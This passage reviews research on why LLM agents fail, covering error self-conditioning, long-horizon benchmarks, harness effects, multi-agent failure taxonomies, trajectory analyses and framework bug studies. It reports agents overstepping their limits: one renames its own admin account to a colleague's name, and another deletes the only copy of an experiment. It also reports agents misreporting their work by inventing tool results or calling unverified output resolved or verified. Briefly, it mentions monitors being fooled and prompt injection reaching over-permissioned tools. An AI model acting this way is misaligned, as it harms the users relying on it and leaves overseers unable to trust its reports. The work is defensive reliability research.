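An agent that fails a long task may have chosen a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or made a slip while carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the slips. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the dictionary supplied the knowledge and the words supplied the plan, the model only had to carry out the steps.

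The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69. The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption behind pⁿ that it stays constant.

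The growing length of the conversation alone could have caused this decline. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers of their own and varied how many were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did matter. But accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of wrong answers. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

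The larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

The Qwen3 "thinking" models, which learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering, avoided self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to pursue a correct result instead of continuing the text. The set-up also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they may simply have worked out each turn afresh. Since most leading models now reason before they answer, self-conditioning may be a greater danger for companies that choose a small, fast model to save money. However, this test covered only one family of thinking models.

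Thinking also let models carry out many more steps within a single turn. The researchers measured how many additions each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete more than six.

Self-conditioning is one cause of failure that a developer can reduce without changing the model, because the harness controls how much of its own past the model sees. When the researchers removed old turns from the conversation, models that did not think first became less prone to repeat their errors. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. The million-step system of Meyerson and colleagues also kept most of the history out of each call. Removing history is harder when an agent handles a real refund, because it may need to remember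 what the customer wrote earlier.

### Where agents break in different kinds of work

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied how failure depends on the kind of work. They tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on more than 700 tasks and collected over 3,100 trajectories from four domains: websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes at least eight actions. They lengthened the tasks in stages and tracked the success rate.

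In all four domains, success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came earliest on websites. Agents working with operating systems and databases stayed moderately successful for longer, while simulated robots got steeply worse when tasks became even slightly longer. An agent that could reliably move one coloured cube might fail completely when the task required three steps in a row. In the three domains other than robotics, the models performed about equally badly after the drop, so a better model would have helped little at that point.

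The comparison between domains is inexact because the researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. They recommend inserting a few extra steps, such as one or two permission checks, into operating-system and database tasks, and joining whole tasks together for websites and robots. A single extension could therefore add one action to an operating-system task and eight to a shopping task. These larger increments may explain part of the early collapse on websites and in robotics. The sharp drop within each domain is better evidence, and it means that a company cannot safely extrapolate from short trials to longer tasks.

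A language model sorted the failures by type. Planning mistakes and lost information, such as an early instruction that the agent later ignored, became more common as tasks grew longer. On 40 failed runs, the model's labels agreed well with a human expert's, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so the boundaries between failure types are somewhat uncertain.

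### Separating the framework from the model

The Princeton study used one harness for each benchmark, a simple tool-calling loop for τ-bench and a general-purpose agent for GAIA, and changed only the model. It therefore cannot show how much an agent's reliability depends on its framework. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other harnesses could produce quite different reliability profiles.

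Faults in a test harness can distort results. While auditing the GAIA harness, the team found that a missing software component made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, whichever model it used. These failures would have raised the consistency score, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent under the formula. Agents could also access the correct answers in a local file or on public websites, which made success too easy. The team fixed these faults before publishing the final results.

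Experiments that keep the model and change the harness have found large effects. CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model scores 33% with the leaderboard's general-purpose harness and 42% with CORE-Agent, a harness for this benchmark. *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the same model scores 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The test cost $87 with Claude Code, compared with $169 with CORE-Agent. According to the leaderboard's *Insights* page, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team about a better harness within days of the first results.

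The harness can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)* reports 51% for that model with CORE-Agent, which is higher than its successor's score with the same harness. A company that tested both models only in CORE-Agent would have picked the older one and missed the newer model's 78%. These success rates show that a harness can change how many tasks an agent solves, but not whether it makes the agent more repeatable.

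Another way to isolate the effect of the surrounding code is to vary how several agents work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same. It covers 260 configurations, tested on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, agents work alone and a final step combines their results. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigns and checks the work. In decentralised teams, agents exchange messages directly. Hybrid teams use both a coordinator and direct messages.

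The benefit depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where the work splits into separate parts, a centralised team did 81% better than the single agent. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Most companies would presumably automate only tasks that an agent already solves much more often than that, so a team of agents may often be the wrong choice. However, each team had to share the computing budget of one agent, so a company willing to pay for more computing might get better results from a team.

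The study found that independent teams amplified spreading errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures refer to errors within the records of runs, not to failed tasks. If a single agent fails on even 6% of its tasks, a team could not fail 17 times as often, because that would exceed 100%.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple bound that helps interpret the measured error amplification. Suppose n agents each do a separate part of a task, each fails independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np, or n times the probability for one agent. Splitting a refund among four such agents would therefore make failure at most four times as likely. A coordinator that catches a share d of the errors lowers this limit from n to n(1 − d). If the measured amplification followed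 this model, the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 would mean that the coordinator caught about three-quarters of the errors. This estimate is rough because errors in real teams spread from one agent to the next and are not independent.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well an arrangement would perform. It explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. Developers could use such a model to choose between a single agent and a team, but not to forecast how often the chosen system would fail.

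A developer can build the same arrangement, such as a centralised team, in LangGraph, CrewAI or Microsoft Agent Framework, and none of these experiments compares those frameworks with one another. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) comes closer to the test needed to compare them. It tests two designs of agent loop by combining repeated runs, reworded tasks and injected faults. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion adds a written review of earlier failures. The benchmark covers GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. To compare the frameworks themselves, researchers would have to build the same agent in each one, with the same model, instructions and tools, and run every task many times.

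## Records of failed runs: where errors enter and why they persist

A success rate shows how often an agent fails, but not why. If a refund agent pays out the wrong sum, it may have misread the email, relied on an outdated policy page or skipped a check, and each cause needs a different repair. To find the cause, researchers read complete records of agent runs step by step and label what went wrong. This is slow, so language models now do much of the labelling, and it is unclear how far their labels can be trusted.

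### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven open-source systems in which several agents work together: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, OpenManus, AppWorld, Magentic-One and AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen. From 150 trajectories they built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three groups:

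- System design: disobeying the task specification, disobeying a role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not knowing when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents: resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning.
- Verification: stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, and checking incorrectly.

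Three annotators applied the definitions to 15 trajectories and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88. A language model then labelled the full set of 1,642. The kappa, which comes from less than 1% of the data, shows that people can apply the definitions consistently but does not show whether the model did.

The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These rates are not comparable across systems because the benchmarks differed, and the systems ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

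Cemri and colleagues also tested whether a better design could prevent failures without a better model. ChatDev, which like MetaGPT imitates a software company, succeeded on 25% of a set of programming tasks. Clearer role descriptions raised this to 34.4%. The rate reached 40.6% with a new structure in which the agents repeated their work until one confirmed that every review comment was resolved. These percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 successes on 32 tasks, so the total gain is about five programs. In AG2, a better prompt raised accuracy on mathematics problems by about 5 percentage points. Some of the failures therefore came from the team's design, but the redesigned ChatDev still failed on most tasks.

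Other research partly supports MAST's groups. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) sorted the error categories of 27 papers into six clusters and found that MAST's groups closely matched two of them. MAST was one of the 27 papers, so this is weaker than independent confirmation. MAST's list also has gaps because, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out, it comes from systems whose agents share a workspace. Three of its failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context, so a shop whose agent negotiates with a supplier's agent would need a different list.

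A more basic limitation is that a failure mode describes a symptom. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues retrace one of MAST's published examples, in which HyperAgent tried to fix a bug in a chart-drawing library that made a slider block other controls. One agent ran a test script that opened a window needing a person to operate it and printed only a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem was resolved, ending with "The above output is just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results and finished the task. MAST's labels for this run are disobeying a role and withholding information. Neither label identifies the point where a check would have helped, when the planning agent accepted an example as a test result.

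### Finding the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems, with labels for where each run went wrong. Of the runs, 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The other 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled automatically. All the tasks are questions from GAIA or AssistantBench, a similar benchmark of web research.

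For each run, annotators named the responsible agent and the "decisive" step. An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the run from a failure into a success. If a run has several such errors, the earliest is the decisive one. For example, suppose a refund agent misreads the delivery date at its first step and therefore wrongly issues a refund at its third. Correcting either step would prevent the wrong payment, so the first step is decisive.

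This was hard to judge from the records. The three expert annotators spent 84 hours on the 184 runs, about 27 minutes per run, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Language models did much worse. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right only 14.2% of the time. When GPT-4o read a whole log of a CaptainAgent run at once, it found the step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest logs, accuracy was close to zero. The models were more useful across many runs, where every method correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures. A company could use such a tool to decide which agent to improve, but not to explain an individual failure, such as a customer's wrong refund.

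### Ninety-five runs read in full

Wang and colleagues looked for the step where a mistake first entered, which may be earlier than the decisive one, and for anything in the run that contradicted the mistake. They gave each trajectory to a separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude, which read it in full and filled in 38 fields covering the mistake's origin, its spread, the evidence against it, any response, and the controls that could have caught it. Claude did not use the human labels. The final set contains 95 failed runs from six systems: 29 by Magentic-One, 59 by CaptainAgent teams, and seven from the MAST collection.

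In the Who&When runs, the median mistake occurred 18% of the way through, which would be about step 6 of a 33-step run. The wrong final output, or the end of the run, came a median of 5.5 steps later. That gap is short because many of the runs had only about nine steps, but it covered 67% of the run.

In 71 of the 95 runs, the mistake first affected the agents' own picture of the task, such as a plan or a list of supposed facts. The most common mistake, in 40 runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25 runs an agent made something up. For example, some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path, and the tool reported success. In ten runs, all by CaptainAgent teams, the manager gave the team a garbled or different task, so the agents never saw the real question.

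The step Claude identified as the error's origin matched the human-labeled "decisive" step in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, the plan usually already contained a wrong assumption that an agent acted on at the decisive step, so an earlier origin does not contradict the human label.

In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These 60 runs make up 88% of the 68.

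An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, mostly by replanning or retrying. Only four responses removed part of the mistake, and none removed all of it.

This last result is less striking than it sounds because the researchers recorded the earliest mistake whose effects reached the final failure, so a mistake that an agent had fully repaired would rarely qualify. But in most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the human label did, the agents had corrected the labelled error and then failed because of another one.

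The figure for unused evidence has a similar bias, because a run in which the agent noticed the evidence in time would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Successful runs may also contain contradictory evidence, but nobody counted how often. The 88% therefore applies only to failed runs, not to agent runs in general.

### The renamed chat account

Wang and colleagues' main example is a run from outside their sample, in which an agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model attempted a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

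The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page with its second browser action. Seven actions later it had changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. It guessed addresses for the repository and the company wiki and searched the web twice, all without success. Then it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL".

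From then on, each time the system prompted it to continue, the agent replied that it was waiting for Alex Turner. It did this 81 times, until the run ended after 22 minutes. It had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside it. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Both mistakes were visible on its screen, where the directory showed a duplicate name and Mike Chen's name appeared above the conversation. Three simple checks could have limited the damage: a rule against changing the user directory, code to compare the recipient with the person named in the task, and a limit on identical replies, after which a person would take over the run. Restoring the agent's own saved state would not have changed the account name back.

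### A final answer that no agent wrote

In many of the Magentic-One runs, the orchestrator asked the model to update a record of the team's progress, and the model provider's content filter rejected the request. The resulting error stopped the orchestrator. The script that ran the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 Who&When trajectories found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the script output an answer. This count is the most reliable result in the study by Wang and colleagues because it does not depend on Claude's judgement.

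In 21 of the 25 runs, human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web-browsing agent. They may still be right about which agent made the decisive error, since an agent could have gone wrong before the crash. In eight of the annotated runs, Claude recorded a harness fault as a second fault after an earlier one, but nobody can tell whether the agents would have recovered if the run had continued.

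This failure came from the harness and the provider, and a better web-browsing agent would not have prevented it. The script could easily have exposed it by reporting an error instead of an answer. With the same fault, a shop could tell a customer that the money was on its way when the run had stopped before the payment.

Harness faults can also drop out of the record when researchers exclude the affected runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line. Of the 5,040 runs in a full set, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure and harness problems. The study excluded these runs to focus on the agents' behaviour. A company assessing a whole system would have to count them, because customers pay for crashed runs too.

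### Newer agents and human labels

Zhao and colleagues then analysed 1,794 runs by seven models from 2025, each in three harnesses, on the same 89 tasks. Claude drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each trajectory and decided the final labels. In half of the 1,184 failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had reached a point from which the agent did not recover, though it might have been able to. Half had shown a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. Someone monitoring a run who waits for a visible error will often step in too late to save it.

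*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes successful runs, so it can measure recovery. People marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs of software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. Agents caught the mistake without help from an error message in only about one run in seven.

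Mistakes also clustered. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Hard tasks produce many errors, which may explain some of this gap, but the gap also fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found when they planted wrong answers in a model's history.

Feedback from the environment seems to matter more than whether an agent notices its own mistakes. The software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases yet solved 72% of the tasks, because tests exposed the errors and confirmed the repairs. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of theirs. A refund agent is probably more like the computer-use agents, since a payment tool confirms that the money was sent but not that the customer was entitled to it.

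Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the agent framework. Their data support the claim about task and feedback better than the claim about frameworks. Most of the runs came from existing collections in which different harnesses had worked on different tasks, so the effects of harness and task are hard to separate. The harnesses were also specialised ones, such as SWE-agent and OpenHands, not LangGraph or CrewAI.

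The annotators also found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. This casts doubt on the idea of a decisive step, though Who&When assigns one to every run.

Reading successful runs revealed harm that the scores did not reflect. A safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, but the benchmark still scored its run as solved.

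The study also gives reason for caution about Claude's labels for the 95 runs it read. When six leading models tried to find the first mistake, the best was right on 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Claude may have done better because it had a detailed protocol and shorter trajectories, and the origin it identified was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs. But Wang and colleagues did not have people check a sample of Claude's records, and they expect that a check would change some labels. The broad finding that mistakes enter early is more certain than the exact shares of each kind of mistake, because Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern using human labels.

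### Why a retry repeats the fault, and what could stop it

A retry usually changes the agent's next action but not the assumption behind it. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that the team was going in circles and made a new plan, but the new plan relied on the same wrong assumption, so the loop returned in another form. Similarly, a refund agent that has read "60 days" on an outdated policy page may respond to a rejected payment by trying a different amount. It will keep failing until something removes "60 days" from its conversation.

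Restoring a checkpoint has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the mistake had also spread to shared state that a restore would not reach. Even in the 35 favourable runs, something would first have had to detect the mistake and find the right checkpoint.

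A simple model shows how much recovery from errors matters. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of going off track at each step and, while off track, a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Over 100 steps, its chance of avoiding final failure is about 10% if it never gets back on track, and about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of getting back. The inputs are illustrative, but the difference explains why a harness that only retries gains so little, since retrying leaves the agent off track.

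For each failed run, Claude also listed the controls that could have detected the mistake and acted on it, and chose the most direct one.

| Control | Runs it could have reached (of 95) | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 70 | 11 |
| Task contract that fixes the goal and limits at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Check of beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
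| Rule that stops or escalates a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance: a recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

Nobody reran the agents with these controls, so the table shows where a control could have acted, not how many failures it would have prevented. The difference between the two may be largest for the independent judge. It comes first only if it recognises the evidence, and the leading models in the study by Rahman and colleagues usually could not locate the first mistake.

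A specialised judge may do better. The same team trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on human-labelled runs. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software-repair benchmark. This method needs several complete attempts, so a shop could use it for refunds only by holding back every payment until Scout had chosen an attempt.

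As with voting, a judge adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the agent. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on automatic payment approval in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source they shared.

Provenance checks and task contracts depend less on a model's judgement. Code can block a delivery date that did not come from the order database, or reject any action outside a list fixed at the start. Such rules are particularly well suited to preventing the fabrications in the 95 runs, but the shop's own developers have to write them, as they do the limits on a payment tool.

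## Bug reports and security advisories for the frameworks themselves

A refund agent can also go wrong because of a bug in the framework, such as one that loses a tool's result before it reaches the model. Users of open-source frameworks report such problems publicly on GitHub. These reports are the most direct evidence about the frameworks rather than the models, although many turn out to concern the user's own code or settings.

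### What users report and request

Zhu and colleagues collected all 15,822 issues that users opened for AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT between January 2023 and March 2026. An issue is a public post that may report a bug, request a feature or ask a question. The researchers kept the issues labelled as bugs or feature requests, and five experts removed vague reports and questions about usage. This left 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests.

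These counts cannot show which framework is most reliable. LangChain received 57% of the issues, but it is also the most widely used of the five. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of runs, which the issues do not include. A framework with 1,000 failures in ten million runs is more reliable than one with 100 failures in 100,000 runs, even though it would attract more reports. People also report only the problems they notice, and companies may not disclose those in their private systems.

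The researchers also compared agent frameworks with deep-learning frameworks, which developers use to build and train neural networks. They sampled 250 bug reports from each agent framework except MetaGPT, which had too few. In the sample, 76% of reports described incorrect behaviour, such as a wrong or missing result, and 5.5% described a crash, compared with 51.4% in an earlier study of deep-learning frameworks.

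Interface problems caused 25.6% of the sampled bugs, compared with 14.7% in deep-learning frameworks. An interface is the set of calls through which one piece of software uses another. Developers had misused an interface in 13.6% of the sampled bugs, and a change to an interface had broken existing code in 12%. Wrong settings, such as missing login details or an incompatible package, caused another 18.9%. Misused interfaces and wrong settings together account for about a third of the sample, and Zhu and colleagues included them even when the mistake was in the user's own code. Most of the reports predate October 2025, when LangChain and LangGraph first promised stable interfaces.

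Of the 5,669 bug reports, 92% concerned problems that appeared while the agent was acting. This category covers reasoning, planning, tool calls, memory and state, which is most of what an agent does, so the figure is less informative than it may seem. Problems are also classified by where a user saw them rather than where they began, so a wrong setting from before the run would count here if it disrupted a later tool call.

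About half of the feature requests (49%) asked for improvements to existing features, and 22% asked for new ones. Users most often wanted more flexible ways to organise agents, tasks and workflows (19%), followed by easier development and deployment (17%), support for more models (16%) and better tools (10%). Another 9% of requests asked for a clearer view of what an agent was doing. Only 3% were mainly about reliability or security, though users probably report many reliability problems as bugs.

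### Wrong results without an error message

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a CrewAI issue, number 3154, in which a developer gave an agent a web search tool. The agent returned what looked like search results, but the tool had never run and the model had made them up.

A refund agent that did this with its order lookup could invent a delivery date of nine days ago, fetch the real refund policy and refund $80 for a kettle delivered last year. Every later step would work as intended, and the run would end normally. If the lookup crashed instead, the run would stop before the payment and the error would appear in a log. Ordinary code could then retry the lookup or pass the case to a clerk.

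A crash can also do harm, for example if it happens between a payment and the shop's recording of it. But a crash leaves a sign that something went wrong, which matters most when nobody is monitoring the agent. If an agent invented delivery dates, the shop might not find out until someone checked the accounts. A provenance check on the delivery date would prevent this particular failure.

Studies differ widely on how many bugs are silent in this way. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Hugging Face's SmolAgents. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) examines bugs in agents built on such frameworks, using Stack Overflow posts and code and issues from GitHub.

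| Study | Bugs examined | Share that were crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Sampled reports from four frameworks | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed bugs in five frameworks | 54% |
| Islam and colleagues | Agents built on frameworks, from Stack Overflow | 60.6% |
| Islam and colleagues | Agents built on frameworks, from GitHub | 47% |
| Chen and colleagues | LangChain and CrewAI bugs that depend on the model's reply | 55% |

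The first two studies share four frameworks, so most of the gap between their results probably comes from how they defined a crash and selected bugs. Zhang and colleagues counted a bug as a crash whenever the framework raised an exception, a program's signal that an operation has failed. Zhu and colleagues counted a bug as a crash if the framework failed to start, stopped unexpectedly or could no longer do its main job, so they could have classed an exception that left a single result missing as incorrect behaviour. Zhu and colleagues' annotators also agreed less about symptoms than about any other category, with a kappa of 0.60. The bugs in Zhang and colleagues' study had all been fixed, so it may contain more crashes because an error message makes a bug easier to find and repair.

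Zhu and colleagues interpret their result as a pattern of silent failures, but 76% probably overestimates the silent share. Among the 409 fixed bugs, 28% involved a wrong output, a wrong internal state, steps in the wrong order, a faulty log or an ignored setting. The 28% may be too low, because nobody reports or fixes a bug they haven't noticed.

### Faults in the framework and faults in the agent built on it

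Zhang and colleagues tried hardest to isolate defects in the framework's own code. They aimed to exclude mistakes by developers using the framework and cases where the model failed although the code worked as intended. About half of the bugs (52%) were general programming mistakes, such as failing to handle a special case, and software engineers already have good methods for finding many of these. Another 22% were specific to agents and involved communication with the model, the information passed to it or the coordination of steps.

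Some bugs would be easy to miss in a short trial. In one AutoGen issue, data left over from the first query made a workflow end too early on the next one. A developer who restarted a refund agent between test customers would never see the bug.

In 14 of the 409 bugs, the framework silently ignored a setting. One LangChain user asked for four GPUs, but the software ran on the CPU. The same kind of fault could disable a limit on spending or the number of steps, so developers should test that each limit actually stops a run. Another 12 bugs produced incomplete or incorrect logs, which would weaken any check that relies on them.

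Switching frameworks would not necessarily avoid these bugs. Zhang and colleagues looked for counterparts to 35 bugs in recent versions of the other frameworks and in their issue lists, and found them for 16. They had chosen many of the 35 for involving features that all the frameworks share, so the proportion for bugs in general is probably lower. They reported 11 of the counterparts to the projects as new bugs, and the maintainers had fixed one by the time the study appeared.

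Mistakes in the developers' own logic were the most common type of bug in the agents that Islam and colleagues studied, at 23% on Stack Overflow and 30% on GitHub. These included missing steps and checks. For example, a refund agent might never compare the delivery date with the 30-day limit, and a better framework would not supply that rule. The high share of crashes on Stack Overflow also fits how people use the forum, since developers are more likely to ask for help with an error message than with an answer that looks right.

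*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) covers frameworks, libraries, tools and finished applications together. It samples 385 faults from 13,602 issues and code changes in 40 projects. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch in data format, where one component returned data in a form another could not use. For example, code that expects a date may receive an empty value.

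The next most common cause, at 22%, was dependency drift, in which a change in outside software breaks a framework that relies on it. For example, CrewAI once could not be installed on Windows because it required a package that did not support Windows. A company can reduce this risk by locking the version of every package it uses and testing updates before deploying them.

The researchers then surveyed 145 practitioners, 84% of whom said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Their answers support the choice of categories but not the percentages, because they rated how relevant each fault was, not how often it happened.

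### Bugs that depend on the model's reply

Chen and colleagues use the term "agent-reactive bugs" for bugs that appear only when the model replies in a certain way and the surrounding code handles that reply badly. They found 255 among 3,037 well-discussed bug reports for LangChain, CrewAI, and the coding agents OpenAI Codex and Google Gemini CLI.

CrewAI issue 668 describes one such bug, in the tool that lets an agent ask a coworker (another agent) a question. The model called the tool but left out the coworker's name. CrewAI set the name to None, Python's empty value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool's code then tried to check how the name began, which caused an error because None is not text. The user saw only a technical message about None, which did not explain that the name was missing.

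The model made a mistake, but the framework could have caught it by checking the input before running the tool. In other cases the model does nothing clearly wrong. One LangChain user connected a small open model, Flan-T5-XL, which answered in conversational English. LangChain stopped with an error because the answer lacked the markers it uses to identify the model's thought and next action. Of the 255 issues, this one drew the most comments and reactions.

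When a model gives a tool unexpected inputs, the outcome seems to depend largely on how the framework handles the error. LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 such cases, and CrewAI showed the raw error in place of a result in 5 of 7. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so that it can try again, but in 13 of 29 cases the agent got stuck in a loop of retries. The comparison is limited because the numbers are small and the users ran different models.

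Silent errors were the most common symptom, accounting for 108 of the 255 bugs. They made up 52% of the bugs in the two coding agents but 23% in the two frameworks. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers selected reports. They included a LangChain issue only if it had a linked code change and comments from at least three people besides the reporter, which probably favours bugs with a visible error.

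Ordinary tests miss these bugs for several reasons. Developers often replace the model with a stand-in that returns a fixed reply, because a real model is slow, costly and unpredictable. If the stand-in always names a coworker, the test never reaches the faulty code. Even with a real model, the reply that triggers the bug may be rare. A bug that appears once in 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 test runs, but it would affect about ten refunds a day in a shop that handles 10,000 a day. Some bugs also need a long conversation or a particular set of files, which a short test lacks.

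Even if the bug does appear, a test can miss it. With the invented search results, the final answer looked normal, and only the record of tool calls showed that no search had taken place. Framework developers also seem to test the code that connects a framework to models too little. Zhang and colleagues found that only 47% of fixes to this code came with a test, compared with 66% of fixes to the code that coordinates agents.

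Chen and colleagues suggest saving the model reply that triggered a bug and replaying it through the harness, so that developers can test a fix without waiting for the model to produce the same reply again. For silent errors, they suggest comparing the actions an agent reports with the record of what it did. However, saved replies cover only known problems, and a new model may produce replies that nobody has recorded.

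Users and maintainers often disagree about whether to fix a problem in the harness or in the model. Users blamed the harness or proposed changing it in 66% of the 255 cases. Maintainers agreed to change the harness in 24% and blamed the model in 15%. In most of the others, they discussed the problem without settling on a fix. For example, one user complained that Codex had overwritten their edits to a file, and suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying the model's changes. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem needed to be solved in the model.

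Most of the repairs that maintainers accepted were simple. They checked tool inputs before use, rejected calls to tools that did not exist, stopped endless loops or let the code accept more reply formats. For example, LangChain had required a plain YES or NO, and one repair let it also accept "Not relevant (NO)". A company that uses an open-source framework can add such checks itself if the maintainers do not.

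### Security advisories

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, the affected versions and any available fix. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, analysed 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. They found only known kinds of coding flaw, most often code injection and command injection, in which a program runs untrusted text as instructions, and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds stored data in a way that may let an attacker run code.

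Language models give attackers a new way to reach these old flaws. Of 100 advisories studied more closely, 37 combined several risks. One recurring combination starts with prompt injection, in which text from outside, such as an email or a web page, changes what the model does. The model's output then goes to a tool that doesn't check it and has more permissions than its task requires. A tool that runs any code the model writes is far more dangerous than a payment tool that accepts only an order number and a sum and verifies both.

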